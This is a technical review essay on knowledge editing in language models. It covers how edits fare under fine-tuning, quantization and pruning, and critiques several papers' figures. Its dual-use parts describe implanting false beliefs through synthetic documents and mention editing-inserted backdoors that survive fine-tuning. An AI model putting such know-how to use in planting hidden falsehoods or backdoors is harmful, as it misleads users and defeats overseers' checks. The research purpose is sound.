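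Researchers tested edited models with negation. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give "English" after "is not". They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3 with AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of the plain prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. When they instead edited in negated statements, such as that her language is *not* English, the model still completed the plain prompt with the ruled-out word in 83.0% of cases.

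This result makes sense because the models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore adds the same correction in both cases. Only the later processing of "not" could change the answer, and the edit does nothing to make that happen.

In another test, Qwen2.5 classified statements built from the new facts as true or false. MEMIT scored 93.4% on CounterFact by the usual measure, but the model classified the new facts correctly in only 37.3% of cases.

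Liu and colleagues' critique is strong on the mechanism, but some of its conclusions go too far. They write that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets, but on WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 rarely gave the new answer when the prompt was negated (4% to 8% of the time, compared with 65% to 78% for plain prompts), which is far from a collapse. Their main tables also have no results for unedited facts, so some of the failures could reflect how language models handle negation in general. An unedited model might well continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which would be correct.

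### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit with synthetic document fine-tuning, a much more expensive way of implanting a fact. Another language model writes a large collection of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact is true, and the target model trains on them. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with the model they used most. They also tried stating the fact in a persuasive prompt.

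Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To measure what they call belief depth, they checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal vectors resembled those for true statements. For example, a model that had absorbed the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when writing code for a smart oven and adjust its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

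AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests, and the document-trained models usually did well. One false fact was that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they actually rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In the published transcripts, the AlphaEdit model gave the true result, while the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

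This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was built for short facts with one subject and one object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph story into single-sentence edits, which they found hard to keep both short and understandable. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. Their results therefore apply more to complicated claims than to edits that change one name.

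Document training had limits too. The model that learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could still tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, except for the more plausible ones.

One experiment by Slocum and colleagues is directly relevant to Wen and Zhang's idea about varied wordings. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had generated them. More variety made little difference to results on direct questions but greatly improved results on the indirect tasks, which suggests that varied text helps the model integrate a fact more deeply.

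It is unknown whether training on synthetic documents makes an implanted fact more durable. Slocum and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on anything else after implanting the facts. They did train one model on descriptions of their technique, but this came before the synthetic documents, so it did not test whether the facts survive later training. There is reason to expect document-trained facts to last longer, because the training draws on many contexts and isn't aimed at a single layer. But they also come from fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning could change the same weights. A replacement model would lack them too, although the owner could reuse the documents to train it.

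### Does shallowness cause the loss?

There is fairly good evidence that edits are shallow, at least for locate-then-edit methods, but much weaker evidence that shallowness makes them disappear under fine-tuning, because almost nobody has measured both in the same models. MALMEN is the clearest example of this gap. Its edits lasted best on Llama 3, but none of the four studies of depth tested it. If MALMEN edits failed the negation test as badly as ROME or MEMIT edits, shallowness as measured by that test could not be what makes an edit fragile.

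The freezing experiments come closest to showing a cause, because varying which layers were trainable changed retention. They support the idea that concentrating a fact in one place makes it vulnerable. They provide no evidence about shortcuts, negation or whether the model uses the fact in its reasoning.

The edited and untouched facts in Wen and Zhang's comparison also differed in two other ways. The edited facts were false and the untouched facts were true, so the untouched facts probably had support from related knowledge elsewhere in the model. An edit that changes the developer of Windows Mobile to Apple conflicts with what the model has learned about Microsoft. The edits were also the last thing each model learned before fine-tuning, and recent learning may be easier to lose than older learning, however the model acquired it.

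A better test would implant the same facts in several ways, for example with ROME, MALMEN and synthetic documents, and measure how deeply each method implants them before giving every model identical fine-tuning. It should include true facts from after the model's training cutoff as well as false ones. Most owners edit a model to correct or update it, so their new facts are usually true. If true edits last longer, experiments on CounterFact overstate how often owners will have to repeat their edits.

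## How many edits survive fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang put at most ten facts into each copy of a model, but an owner with a long list of corrections would put hundreds or thousands into the same few matrices. Cheng and colleagues measured how many edits survived at that larger scale, in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Some models lost almost no edits and others lost all of them. Much of this variation comes from the models and the training settings, and some is probably due to errors in the published tables.

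### Models, edits and training

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and dropped a distilled DeepSeek model because editing worked poorly on it. They used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to insert 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact, and ran fewer tests with MEND. They then fine-tuned most of the edited models on eight sets of commonsense questions, seven multiple-choice and one yes-or-no, and a few instead on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

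Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside each large weight matrix. An edited layer then uses $W_0 + \Delta + BA$, where $W_0$ is the weight matrix before editing and $\Delta$ is the edit. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each weight vector separately from its direction.

Under LoRA, the edit is still in the frozen matrix even when the model no longer gives the new answer. Unless someone has merged $BA$ into the main weights, the owner can recover the new answer by removing the added matrices, though the model then loses what it learned in fine-tuning.

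Cheng and colleagues also scored the original models, models they had only edited, and models they had only fine-tuned. These scores are essential for interpreting the rest.

### Survival on zsRE

These are some of the efficacy scores on zsRE, which has the stricter test of the two datasets. All the fine-tuning here used the commonsense questions.

| Model and edits | Fine-tuning | Before | After | Unedited model, same fine-tuning | Gain kept |
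|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT | Full | 99.07% | 97.95% | 22.67% | about 100% |
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT | LoRA | 99.07% | 88.79% | 23.42% | 86% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT | LoRA | 96.63% | 66.52% | 23.42% | 59% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 MEMIT | LoRA | 77.85% | 43.51% | 32.74% | 24% |
| Llama 2, 100 MEMIT | LoRA | 86.03% | 76.30% | 46.92% | 73% |
| Llama 2, 100 AlphaEdit | LoRA | 93.33% | 57.96% | 46.92% | 23% |
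| Llama 2, 1,000 AlphaEdit | LoRA | 93.23% | 50.45% | 46.92% | 7% |
| Llama 2, 100 MEMIT | Full | 86.03% | 22.67% | 22.67% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues don't report the last column, but it follows from their figures. If $E$ is the edited model's efficacy and $B$ is the unedited model's score on the same test,

$$\text{gain kept} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{before}}}.$$

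The values are approximate, because the paper gives one unedited score per model and uses it for every number of edits.

In the Llama 2 row with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the score falls from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA fine-tuning. Llama 2 answers many zsRE questions correctly without editing, and the unedited model scores 46.92% after the same training. The edits therefore added 47.6 points before fine-tuning but only 3.5 afterwards. Without the correction, about half the edits would seem to have survived.

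The scoring presumably gives partial credit for answers in which only some tokens are right, since counting correct facts across 100 edits would give a whole percentage, not 86.03%. Partial credit would also help explain why unedited models do so well.

#### Differences between models

Edits lasted best in GPT-J. Averaged over the editing and fine-tuning methods, zsRE efficacy fell by about 16% of its starting value in GPT-J, compared with about 40% in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, but Llama 2 lost more efficacy than GPT-J despite being larger (6.74 billion weights versus 6.05 billion).

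Full fine-tuning caused the largest average loss, 38%, compared with 29% for LoRA and 30% for DoRA, but its losses ranged from 4.5% in GPT-J to 74% in Llama 2.

Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged Llama 2 in general. In the model with 100 MEMIT edits, the score on unrelated facts fell from 31.68% to 14.58%, and the model averaged only 35.75% on the commonsense questions it had trained on, compared with 77.95% after LoRA. This run is therefore little evidence that edits are especially fragile. GPT-J also learned less from full fine-tuning than from LoRA (36.95% against 60.80%), so its edits may have survived almost perfectly partly because it learned less. Wen and Zhang avoided this problem by stopping every run at a fixed score.

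#### Number of edits

Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the original efficacy when the model had more edits. After editing with MEMIT and fine-tuning with LoRA, GPT-J lost 10% of its edit efficacy with 100 edits, 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 10,000. GPT-2 XL lost 27%, 44% and 68%, respectively.

One plausible reason is that all the edits share the same few matrices. MEMIT has to compromise between edits whose keys overlap, so each may start with a smaller lead over competing answers. Large numbers of edits also degrade the model before fine-tuning begins. Suresh and Hariharan extended AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits and found a gradual decline in general abilities that varied a lot between models. GPT-J again did best, recovering almost fully after a drop at 5,000 edits.

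#### Editing methods

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's. This looks right for Llama 2, where MEMIT kept 73% of its gain and AlphaEdit kept 23% after 100 edits and LoRA fine-tuning.

They add that the gap widens at 10,000 edits, which they take as a sign that AlphaEdit becomes more vulnerable. But MEMIT's 10,000 edits had barely worked in Llama 2 before fine-tuning. Efficacy was 48.62%, only 3 points above the unedited model, so fine-tuning had almost no editing effect to remove.

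GPT-2 XL doesn't fit the pattern. After LoRA, AlphaEdit lost slightly more of its efficacy than MEMIT with 100 edits (30% versus 27%), but less with the two larger numbers of edits (41% versus 44%, and 59% versus 68%).

The MEND results are odd, and they are weak evidence of how long MEND edits last. On zsRE, DoRA training lowered MEND's efficacy by 17 to 19 points in all eight tests, across four models and two numbers of edits, while the other methods' losses varied widely. On CounterFact, MEND scored below 1% even before fine-tuning. An unedited model scores between 11% and 20%, so it appears that either the editing went wrong or the scoring differed.

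#### Training data

Fine-tuning on HotpotQA usually removed more edits than fine-tuning on the commonsense questions. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, efficacy was 75.56% after DoRA fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 89.87% after DoRA fine-tuning on the commonsense questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that knowledge-rich training data may do more harm, but acknowledge that their training settings may not have suited HotpotQA. Some HotpotQA questions may also have touched on the edited facts. Wen and Zhang removed such overlaps from their data, but Cheng and colleagues don't mention doing so when they describe their set-up.

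### CounterFact scores make survival look better

Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 20% on CounterFact's more lenient test. It scored 92.94% with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, then 53.91% after LoRA fine-tuning, so the edits kept only 46% of their gain over the unedited model. Dividing 53.91 by 92.94 gives a higher figure, 58%, because it includes the 20% the model scores without edits.

The measured loss can depend heavily on the test. After LoRA fine-tuning, the score of GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits fell by 4.76 points on CounterFact and 30.11 points on zsRE. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to zsRE being a stricter test.

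After full fine-tuning, the edited versions of Llama 2 scored between 47% and 49% on CounterFact. This is not good evidence that nearly half the edits survived, because the version with no edits rose from 11.37% to 45% after the same training. The unedited version's score on prompts about neighbouring facts also fell, from 91% to 50%. These scores suggest that the model no longer distinguishes between the original answer and the edited one.

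The main results table also contains an error. For Llama 2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits, the CounterFact figures repeat the zsRE ones (51.38% before fine-tuning and 10.22% after full fine-tuning). The paper's detailed results give 100% and 47.6% for CounterFact, which fit much better with the scores for 100 and 10,000 edits.

Other repeated figures are harder to correct. GPT-J and Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits each have the same three zsRE scores before and after DoRA, to two decimal places. This apparently perfect survival is probably a copying error. In GPT-2 XL, 100 AlphaEdit edits followed by full fine-tuning produce the same three zsRE scores as full fine-tuning with no edits. Fine-tuning may have erased the edits completely, or somebody may have evaluated the wrong model. Even the 22.67% for Llama 2 in the table above is doubtful, because unedited Llama 2 and unedited GPT-J have identical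 scores after full fine-tuning.

The general finding that fine-tuning removes many edits still holds, because dozens of results without this problem also show the loss. However, a single table cell is not reliable on its own.

### The edit flip ratio

A change in efficacy is a net figure. Some edits stop working during fine-tuning while others start to work, and the two partly cancel. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, which follows only the edits that worked at first:

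$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 20 of those 90 fail and 5 of the other 10 begin to work. Efficacy falls by 15 points, from 90% to 75%, but the flip ratio, the share of working edits that later fail, is 20/90, or about 22%. The flip ratio is more useful to an owner who needs particular facts to stay fixed.

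The measure is good, but the published values, all for GPT-J, don't match the efficacy scores. With 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, efficacy was 100% both before and after LoRA, so the ratio must be zero, but the reported value is 3%. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, DoRA lowered efficacy by 66 points, but the reported ratio is 0%.

The worst-case flip ratio in the paper's abstract, 25.27% for AlphaEdit on zsRE in GPT-J, has the same weakness. In the matching test, LoRA fine-tuning after 10,000 edits reduced efficacy from 89.81% to 49.97%. If both measures counted whole facts, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed. Partial credit for multi-token answers might explain some of the difference on zsRE, but it can't explain the CounterFact case. The efficacy scores, corrected for the unedited model, are a safer guide to how much survived.

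### Edits that last, vanish or appear late

Cheng and colleagues also read individual answers and sorted the edits into four groups. Stable edits work before and after fine-tuning, erased edits work only before, emergent edits work only after, and impossible edits never work.

The examples of edits that survived fine-tuning tend to have common words as their new answers, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano". Edits with rarer answers seem to disappear more easily. One edit made the model place the lichen family Ramalinaceae in the order Lecanorales. After fine-tuning, the model answered "Ramalinaceae", repeating the name from the question.

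Frequency could also explain emergent edits, which appear only after fine-tuning. One edit was supposed to make the model give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Training on questions and answers may have taught the model to name a language when asked for one, and English is the most likely language to name. If so, some emergent edits match the intended answer only by chance. The same could be true of some stable edits, which would make frequent answers look more durable than they are.

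When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer often doesn't come back. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London. The old answer did return in another case, where an edit had changed a television programme's country from India to Poland and fine-tuning changed it back to India.

Wen and Zhang measured this more systematically by tracking the probability of the answer's first word for 50 ROME edits while GPT-2 XL trained on web text. As the edited answer became less likely, related words became more likely just as quickly, while the original answer stayed unlikely. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Intel, which had not been among the unedited model's top three answers, overtook Apple within 0.8 epochs and reached 24.7% after two. The model apparently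 retained the information that the answer was a technology company but lost the specific company.

After an update, an owner should therefore test whether the model gives the new answer. Checking whether the old answer has returned would miss the Philadelphia and Windows Mobile failures, and the CounterFact test might miss them too.

### Which layers to train

If fine-tuning damages edits by changing the edited matrices, freezing those matrices should protect the edits. Wen and Zhang found some support for this in GPT-2 XL. Cheng and colleagues instead report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. They also report that training only the edited layers removed the most, and recommend it for removing unwanted edits.

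Their main evidence is a test on Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, CounterFact and DoRA. But the figures for "all layers" in that test contradict the figures for the same setting elsewhere in the paper:

| Layers trained | Efficacy, 100 edits | Efficacy, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given in the layer test | 98.00% | 90.55% |
| All, as given in the full Llama 2 results | 61.00% | 56.90% |
| Edited layers only | 66.00% | 57.80% |
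| Other layers only | 72.00% | 60.30% |

The likely explanation is a mix-up between models. The scores of 98.00% and 90.55% are exactly those listed for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and the accompanying scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring facts also match. The unedited model's score of 20% in the same test is also that of GPT-2 XL (Llama 2's is 11.37%). The layer test therefore seems to compare partial training of Llama 2 with full-depth training of GPT-2 XL.

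The surprising result does not appear in Llama 2's own figures. Training all the layers removed the most edits, and freezing the edited layers saved a few of them. The differences are small enough to be due to chance on the original prompts but are larger on reworded ones. With 1,000 edits, the model passed 42.85% of the reworded prompts after training all layers, 60.95% after training only the edited layers and 54.40% after training only the others.

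The results for GPT-J were different again. With 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, efficacy was 89.87% after DoRA on all layers, 95.79% after training only the edited layers and 86.39% after training only the others. Sparing the edited layers did not help preserve the edits, and training them alone did the edits little harm. However, training only the edited layers gave an average score of about 41% on the eight sets of commonsense questions, compared with 67% for training all layers. Using this method to remove an unwanted edit from GPT-J would therefore leave most edits in place and produce a model that performs poorly on the task.

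The paper's summaries also conflict on whether training the edited layers helps remove edits. Its abstract recommends this, but the conclusion of another version states that it does not help.

Wen and Zhang's result can still be right, because they froze much more of the network. Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers and trained the layers before and after them. Training the earlier layers can shift the keys that the edits depend on, and training the later layers can change how they use the value an edit returns.

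So the two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Freezing most of the network protects edits better than freezing the edited layers alone, which offers weak protection at best. A useful follow-up would compare freezing only the edited layers with freezing every layer up to and including the last edited one, using the same model and edits.

### What fine-tuning does to internal vectors

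To find out why edits fail, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. For a prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, they recorded the vector $h_\ell(x)$ in the original model and again after editing, after fine-tuning, and after both. The shift caused by editing, for example, is

$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{ed}}(x) = h_\ell^{\text{edited}}(x) - h_\ell(x).$$

They measured the length of each shift and the cosine between pairs of shifts, averaged over prompts about the edited facts and prompts from the commonsense questions.

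Fine-tuning moved the vectors much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. The shift from editing began at the edited layers, while fine-tuning affected a wider range of layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the broad changes from fine-tuning overwrite the small, local change from the edit.

The sizes are informative, but the angle doesn't support overwriting as well as they suggest. If $e$ is the edit's shift and $f$ is a shift at right angles to it, then

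$$e \cdot (e + f) = \|e\|^2 + e \cdot f = \|e\|^2.$$

Fine-tuning leaves the part of the vector that points along the edit as long as before. To cancel the edit, it would have to change the vector in the opposite direction, which would give a negative cosine. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the near-zero cosine is roughly what one would expect if the changes from fine-tuning were unrelated to the edit.

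An edit could still fail indirectly. Transformers rescale their vectors at each layer, so a large sideways shift can shrink the edit's part relative to the rest. The later layers may also respond differently to the same signal, which would fit Wen and Zhang's experiment with edits in layer 1. Cheng and colleagues' averages can't distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing the shifts for erased edits with those for stable edits in the same model would be a better test. Cheng and colleagues also describe their results inconsistently, with one passage calling the shifts in the two fine-tuned models (with and without edits) the least similar pair and another calling them the most similar.

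They also argue that catastrophic forgetting, the general loss of old knowledge during new training, is unlikely to be the cause, because edited models still learned the commonsense task well. But learning a new task doesn't show that a model has kept its old knowledge. Scores on unrelated facts are better evidence. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA only lowered that score from 34.30% to 32.11% but removed nearly all of the edits' gain. General forgetting can't easily explain that result, but it could explain much of what happened to Llama 2 under full fine-tuning.

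### The null-space explanation for AlphaEdit

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method confines them to the null space, the directions that ordinary inputs barely use. Changes in those directions don't affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits.

They offer this as a possible explanation and don't test it. For the simplest kind of training, the argument actually points the other way. Plain gradient descent changes a matrix by

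$$D = -\eta \sum_i g_i k_i^T,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $k_i$ is the key for each training input and $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output. For an edited subject with key $k_e$, the layer's output then changes by

$$Dk_e = -\eta \sum_i g_i\,(k_i^T k_e).$$

If the training keys have no overlap with $k_e$, every term is zero and the output for that subject stays the same. This holds even without a penalty to protect the null space, because the gradient has no component in it.

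In practice, common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can spread changes into directions that the training inputs don't use. LoRA normally starts with a random matrix $A$, so $BA$ can respond to an edited key that resembles nothing in the training data. The explanation might still hold because of these effects. The effect of LoRA's random start is especially easy to test, because an experimenter could choose a starting $A$ that maps the null space to zero.

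AlphaEdit's directions may also not be fully separate from the ones ordinary text uses. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures how much edits disturb outputs they should preserve. With Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, the disturbance from AlphaEdit grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded MEMIT's, because AlphaEdit only approximates the null space. If its changes extend into ordinary directions, fine-tuning on ordinary text will presumably affect some of them, even if it changes nothing in the null space.

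The explanation also has to account for the cases where AlphaEdit's edits lasted as well as MEMIT's or better. On CounterFact, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL fell from 100% to 96% after LoRA fine-tuning, while MEMIT's fell from 97% to 83%. A weakness built into AlphaEdit should have shown up there too. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that AlphaEdit's edits are much more fragile than MEMIT's in Llama 2.

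### Training that reinforces an edit

Further training can also support an edit, and *EtCon* (2025) uses it as the second half of the editing process. It first fine-tunes selected feed-forward layers on the new fact, limiting each step so that the model's behaviour doesn't change too much. It then applies reinforcement learning to the model's own full answers, with a reward designed to make them consistent with the new fact.

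The aim is for a model that passes an editing test to also use the edited fact in its normal answers. This differs from making the edit survive unrelated training, though an edit that influences whole answers may be able to weaken further before it is lost. A simpler precaution based on the same idea is to include the edited facts in the fine-tuning data. The model's owner already has a list of them, and a few thousand extra examples would add little to the cost of most training runs.

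Some people would prefer edits to be less durable. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that attackers can publish models with malicious edits, and they cite work in which backdoors inserted by editing survived fine-tuning.

Editing a model before fine-tuning it can also lower the fine-tuned model's performance. In 122 of 144 cases in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the edited model scored lower on the commonsense questions after fine-tuning than the same model fine-tuned without edits. An owner who wants to keep the edits could avoid both this loss and the erosion of the edits by fine-tuning first, but would then have to edit every fine-tuned copy separately.

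## Editing a model and then compressing it

People often compress models to run them on smaller machines, and the same choice of order comes up. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Published models usually use 16 bits per weight, and reducing that to 4 makes a model up to four times smaller, according to *QTALE* (2026). Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Both methods change the matrices that hold the edits, so compression is an update to an edited model even though it adds no new knowledge.

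### What rounding does to a small weight change

A simple quantizer takes a group of weights and rounds each one to the nearest multiple of a step $s$. For $N$ bits, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the formula

$$Q(w) = s\cdot\text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and about 0.006 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. An edit that raises it to 0.33 has no effect, because 0.33 also rounds to 0.3. If an edit raises it to 0.36, the weight rounds to 0.4, so the increase becomes 0.1 instead of 0.04.

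Rounding preserves an edit on average but makes it noisy, even when all the edit's changes are smaller than the rounding step $s$. The claim in *CACHE-UK* (Lakra and Feng, 2026) that rounding wipes out such edits is too strong. The original weights can lie anywhere between two grid values, so a change of size $d$ pushes a weight over a rounding boundary with probability $d/s$. When it does, the weight moves by a full step, so the average change is still $d$. The layer's output adds up thousands of these changes, so much of the noise cancels. If a layer has $n$ inputs of similar strength, the edit's signal exceeds the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/s}$. With GPT-J's 16,384-entry keys, even changes of a thousandth of a step would give a factor of 4.

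This argument fails for a model that is already quantized. Its weights are exactly on the grid, so rounding reverses any change smaller than half a step. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this deliberately in *In-Cell Learning* to make updates easy to withdraw. They taught facts to published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, keeping each weight's change inside its rounding interval. With the changes stored separately at higher precision, the models learned 83% to 99% of the facts. Rounding to the original grid then restored the published weights exactly, without the new facts. The experiment shows that rounding can completely erase a large body of knowledge.

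Compression can also weaken unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving out particular information. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the weight changes in one such case, on Llama 2 7B. The average change was about 0.00003, while the 4-bit step (the gap between adjacent rounded values) was 0.268, so over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. That step is unusually coarse, since common formats give each small block of weights its own step.

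Knowledge edits probably change the weights they touch by much more than unlearning does. Holmov and colleagues give the average size of a ROME change as 18.47 in GPT-2 XL and 3.91 in Llama 3.2 3B. If these figures are norms of the whole edited matrix, they come to about 0.006 and 0.0008 per weight, or roughly 200 and 26 times the unlearning change. Edits should therefore survive rounding better than unlearning does, but how much better has to be measured.

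### Editing and compressing Llama 3 in both orders

The main experiment is in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, first released in July 2024. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues put zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B, 50 at a time, and averaged the results over ten batches. They used three editing methods: MEMIT, fine-tuning of layers 4 to 8, and LoRA.

They combined each with four compression methods. Wanda estimates a weight's importance by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then prunes the least important weights. SparseGPT selects weights to prune by solving a regression problem. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. AWQ identifies the weights that process the strongest signals and protects them from rounding error.

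Edit success here is the overlap between the model's answer and the intended one, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that exactly 90% of the edits worked. The unedited model scored 2%, so nearly all of the 90% comes from the edits.

The study defines two measures. If $a$ is edit success when editing comes first and $b$ is edit success when compression comes first, then at a single compression strength

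$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(a,b), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |a-b|.$$

(The paper's formula for the first measure uses the minimum, but its description and published values use the maximum.) With fine-tuning and 4-bit GPTQ, for example, $a$ is 79% and $b$ is 44%, so the order-free error is 0.21 and the order sensitivity is about 0.35. A low order-free error means that at least one order works well, but not necessarily both.

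The table gives edit success in percent, with editing first before the slash and compression first after it.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 89 | 100 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 99 / 99 | 94 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95 / 99 | 93 / 92 | 91 / 100 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 70 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 46 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 99 / 99 | 94 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 79 / 44 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |
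| GPTQ, 3 bits | 27 / 10 | 35 / 12 | 8 / 1 |
| SparseGPT, 25% pruned | 96 / 99 | 87 / 91 | 86 / 85 |
| SparseGPT, 45% pruned | 64 / 96 | 62 / 62 | 36 / 64 |
| SparseGPT, 65% pruned | 12 / 89 | 3 / 18 | 7 / 37 |
| Wanda, 25% pruned | 96 / 99 | 70 / 95 | 87 / 95 |
| Wanda, 45% pruned | 65 / 94 | 75 / 72 | 37 / 74 |

Quantization to 8 bits harmed none of the edits. At 4 bits, AWQ kept MEMIT's edits intact and removed a few of the others, while GPTQ removed many of the fine-tuning and LoRA edits. Pruning 45% of the weights after editing caused large losses with all three methods.

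MEMIT's score rose from 89% to 94% after 8-bit rounding. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the edits, so differences of about 5 points probably mean little.

The harsher compression settings also damage the model in general. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3 scored 62% uncompressed, 60% at 4 bits and 52% to 54% with 45% of its weights pruned. At 2 bits it scored close to guessing, so the loss of nearly every edit at that setting is weak evidence about editing in particular.

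When models were edited by fine-tuning and compressed by 45% Wanda pruning, edit success was 65% with editing first and 94% with compression first. The MMLU score was 52% in both orders.

#### A doubtful result for MEMIT and Wanda

The study's largest reported order sensitivity for MEMIT combined with compression is 0.24, with 25% Wanda pruning. It comes from the 70% edit success in the table, which is probably a fluke or an error. Edit success was higher after more pruning (85% at 35% pruned and 75% at 45%), and the order made almost no difference at those levels. The same combination had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on Mistral 7B and 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B.

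Another experiment in the paper also suggests that pruning did not reduce edit success to 70%. Edit success was 99.5% after MEMIT, then 25% Wanda pruning, then an unlearning method. For the 70% figure to be right, the unlearning step would have had to repair the edits. The published standard error of 0.03 is much too small to explain the discrepancy.

### Why compressing first often works better

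If the model is compressed first, the editing method works on the already damaged network. MEMIT, for instance, searches for a value that produces the right answer in the pruned model. If the model is pruned after editing, nothing corrects for the damage, and the edit lasts only if its original margin was large enough.

Holmov and colleagues' tests suggest that when pruning reverses an edit, much of the effect comes from losing the original weights, not just the changes the edit made to them. They pruned the edited layer's weights, smallest first, and had to remove about 40% in GPT-2 XL and 50% in Llama 3.2 3B to reverse most edits. Restoring the same weights to their values from before the edit was far less effective at reversing edits than setting them to zero.

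When Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested compression first, they compressed the model twice. Most compressed formats can't be edited directly, so they expanded the compressed model, edited it and compressed it again with the same method.

This fits the GPTQ results. After the first compression the weights are on the quantization grid, so the second should round slightly changed weights back to their earlier values. Fine-tuning and LoRA edits did much worse in this order at 4 bits, while MEMIT edits did only slightly worse, perhaps because MEMIT makes larger changes.

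The AWQ results are harder to explain. Fine-tuning took 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which with a typical optimiser moves a weight by about 0.00025 at most. In a 3-bit group whose largest weight is 0.05, adjacent rounding levels are 0.0125 apart. A second rounding on the same grid should have erased nearly all of these changes, yet edit success was 100%. The AWQ models may have been scored before their second compression. In that case, the figures are for a compressed model whose edited layers were still at full precision, and they overstate how well a finished 3-bit or 4-bit model would retain the edits.

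### Newer tests

All the models in that study date from 2023 or 2024. Later work covers parts of the question, but none repeats the comparison of both orders on a current model with standard editing methods.

Lakra and Feng edited OpenLLaMA-3B, already quantized to 4 bits, using facts about British companies. Every method scored close to 100% on the original prompts. On reworded prompts, their versions of ROME, MEMIT and two other baselines scored only 12% to 22%, and their own method scored 28%. They attribute the poor generalisation to quantization, but they did not run the same edits on an uncompressed copy, so the cause could equally be the model's small size or their adaptations of the methods. Also, 4-bit rounding would not affect the edits made by their own method, which stores them in a LoRA matrix separate from the quantized weights. The results come from a single run.

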